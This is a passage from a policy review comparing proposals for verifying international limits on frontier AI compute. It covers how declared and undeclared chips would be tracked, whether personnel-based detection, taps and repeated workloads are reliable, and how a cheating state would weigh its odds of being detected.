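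These numbers may be too optimistic for a treaty. A state can choose loyal people, watch them and punish their families, so the chance per person could be far below 1 percent. It would also need fewer engineers as AI systems took over more of their work. Baker and colleagues accept that the reliability of personnel-based methods is unclear.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. Such evidence is hard to share because publishing it may expose the source, and a rival can dismiss it as invented. An agreement could address this by letting a suspicious party demand an inspection of a particular site. In the draft treaty, however, the council that must approve these inspections initially consists of the United States and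 China and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own site.

People can also expose attempts to avoid other checks. A state might build a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it.

### How the main proposals treat existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would move chips into monitored facilities. The table compares the plans that give the most attention to existing chips.

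| Proposal | Chips that owners declare | Chips that nobody declares |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | Register them, recall and retrofit some, and inspect the rest at random | Search with intelligence agencies and tolerate a small remainder |
| Scher and colleagues | Gather them in monitored sites and switch off any that inspectors cannot verify | Search for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
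| Baker and colleagues | Use taps, sensors and repeated workloads | Trace chips from maker to owner, and rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Follow Scher and colleagues, with complete shutdown as a last resort | Monitor or dismantle them if found, but expect small sites to escape |

The plans differ most on how many missing chips are acceptable. Aarne and Petrie think a census could reduce unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming cards, which they would exempt. They argue that those with the most computing power will stay ahead of anyone with a small hidden cluster and can use their more capable AI for defense. Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

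Each position makes sense for the agreement it belongs to. A census that misses 1 percent of chips might be acceptable in an agreement that sets safety rules for frontier AI, because the declared projects would keep their lead. The same census might be dangerous in an agreement that freezes frontier AI development.

### Whether taps and repeated workloads are enough at declared sites

Scher and colleagues consider consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying all existing chips, because current accelerators have limited security. Until the technology matures, they expect verification to require either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about external devices, which don't rely on a chip's own security.

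The disagreement is partly about timing. The draft treaty also lists power measurements, network measurements and repeated workloads among its methods. Baker and colleagues want tamper-evident housings and random inspections to protect their devices, and they say a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve several open problems. Even declared sites would therefore need inspectors at the start of an agreement.

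Later, the answer would depend on the limit. At a limit of 10²⁷, well-tested taps and repeated workloads would probably be enough, because their margin of error could hide only a tiny fraction of that much work. At 10²⁴, that margin alone could hide a violation at a large site, and taps would miss a run inside an NVL72 rack or a Google pod. The parties would then have to restrict those machines further, switch them off, or accept a higher limit.

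Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about monitored sites and argue that smaller violations don't weaken monitoring. Their argument has a similar gap because it leaves out legacy chips without built-in security, and they treat it as an open question whether external devices can cover every case.

An agreement that restricts running models (inference) as well as training them would require monitoring a larger share of clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference takes relatively few chips, so checking how chips are used would give high confidence only if the parties monitored virtually all relevant clusters.

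Better devices at declared sites would not close that gap because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If monitoring would catch 99 percent of violations at declared sites but the parties would find only 30 percent of hidden ones, a cheating state would hide its project and face a 30 percent chance of detection. Improving the taps would not change that chance, but a more complete census might.
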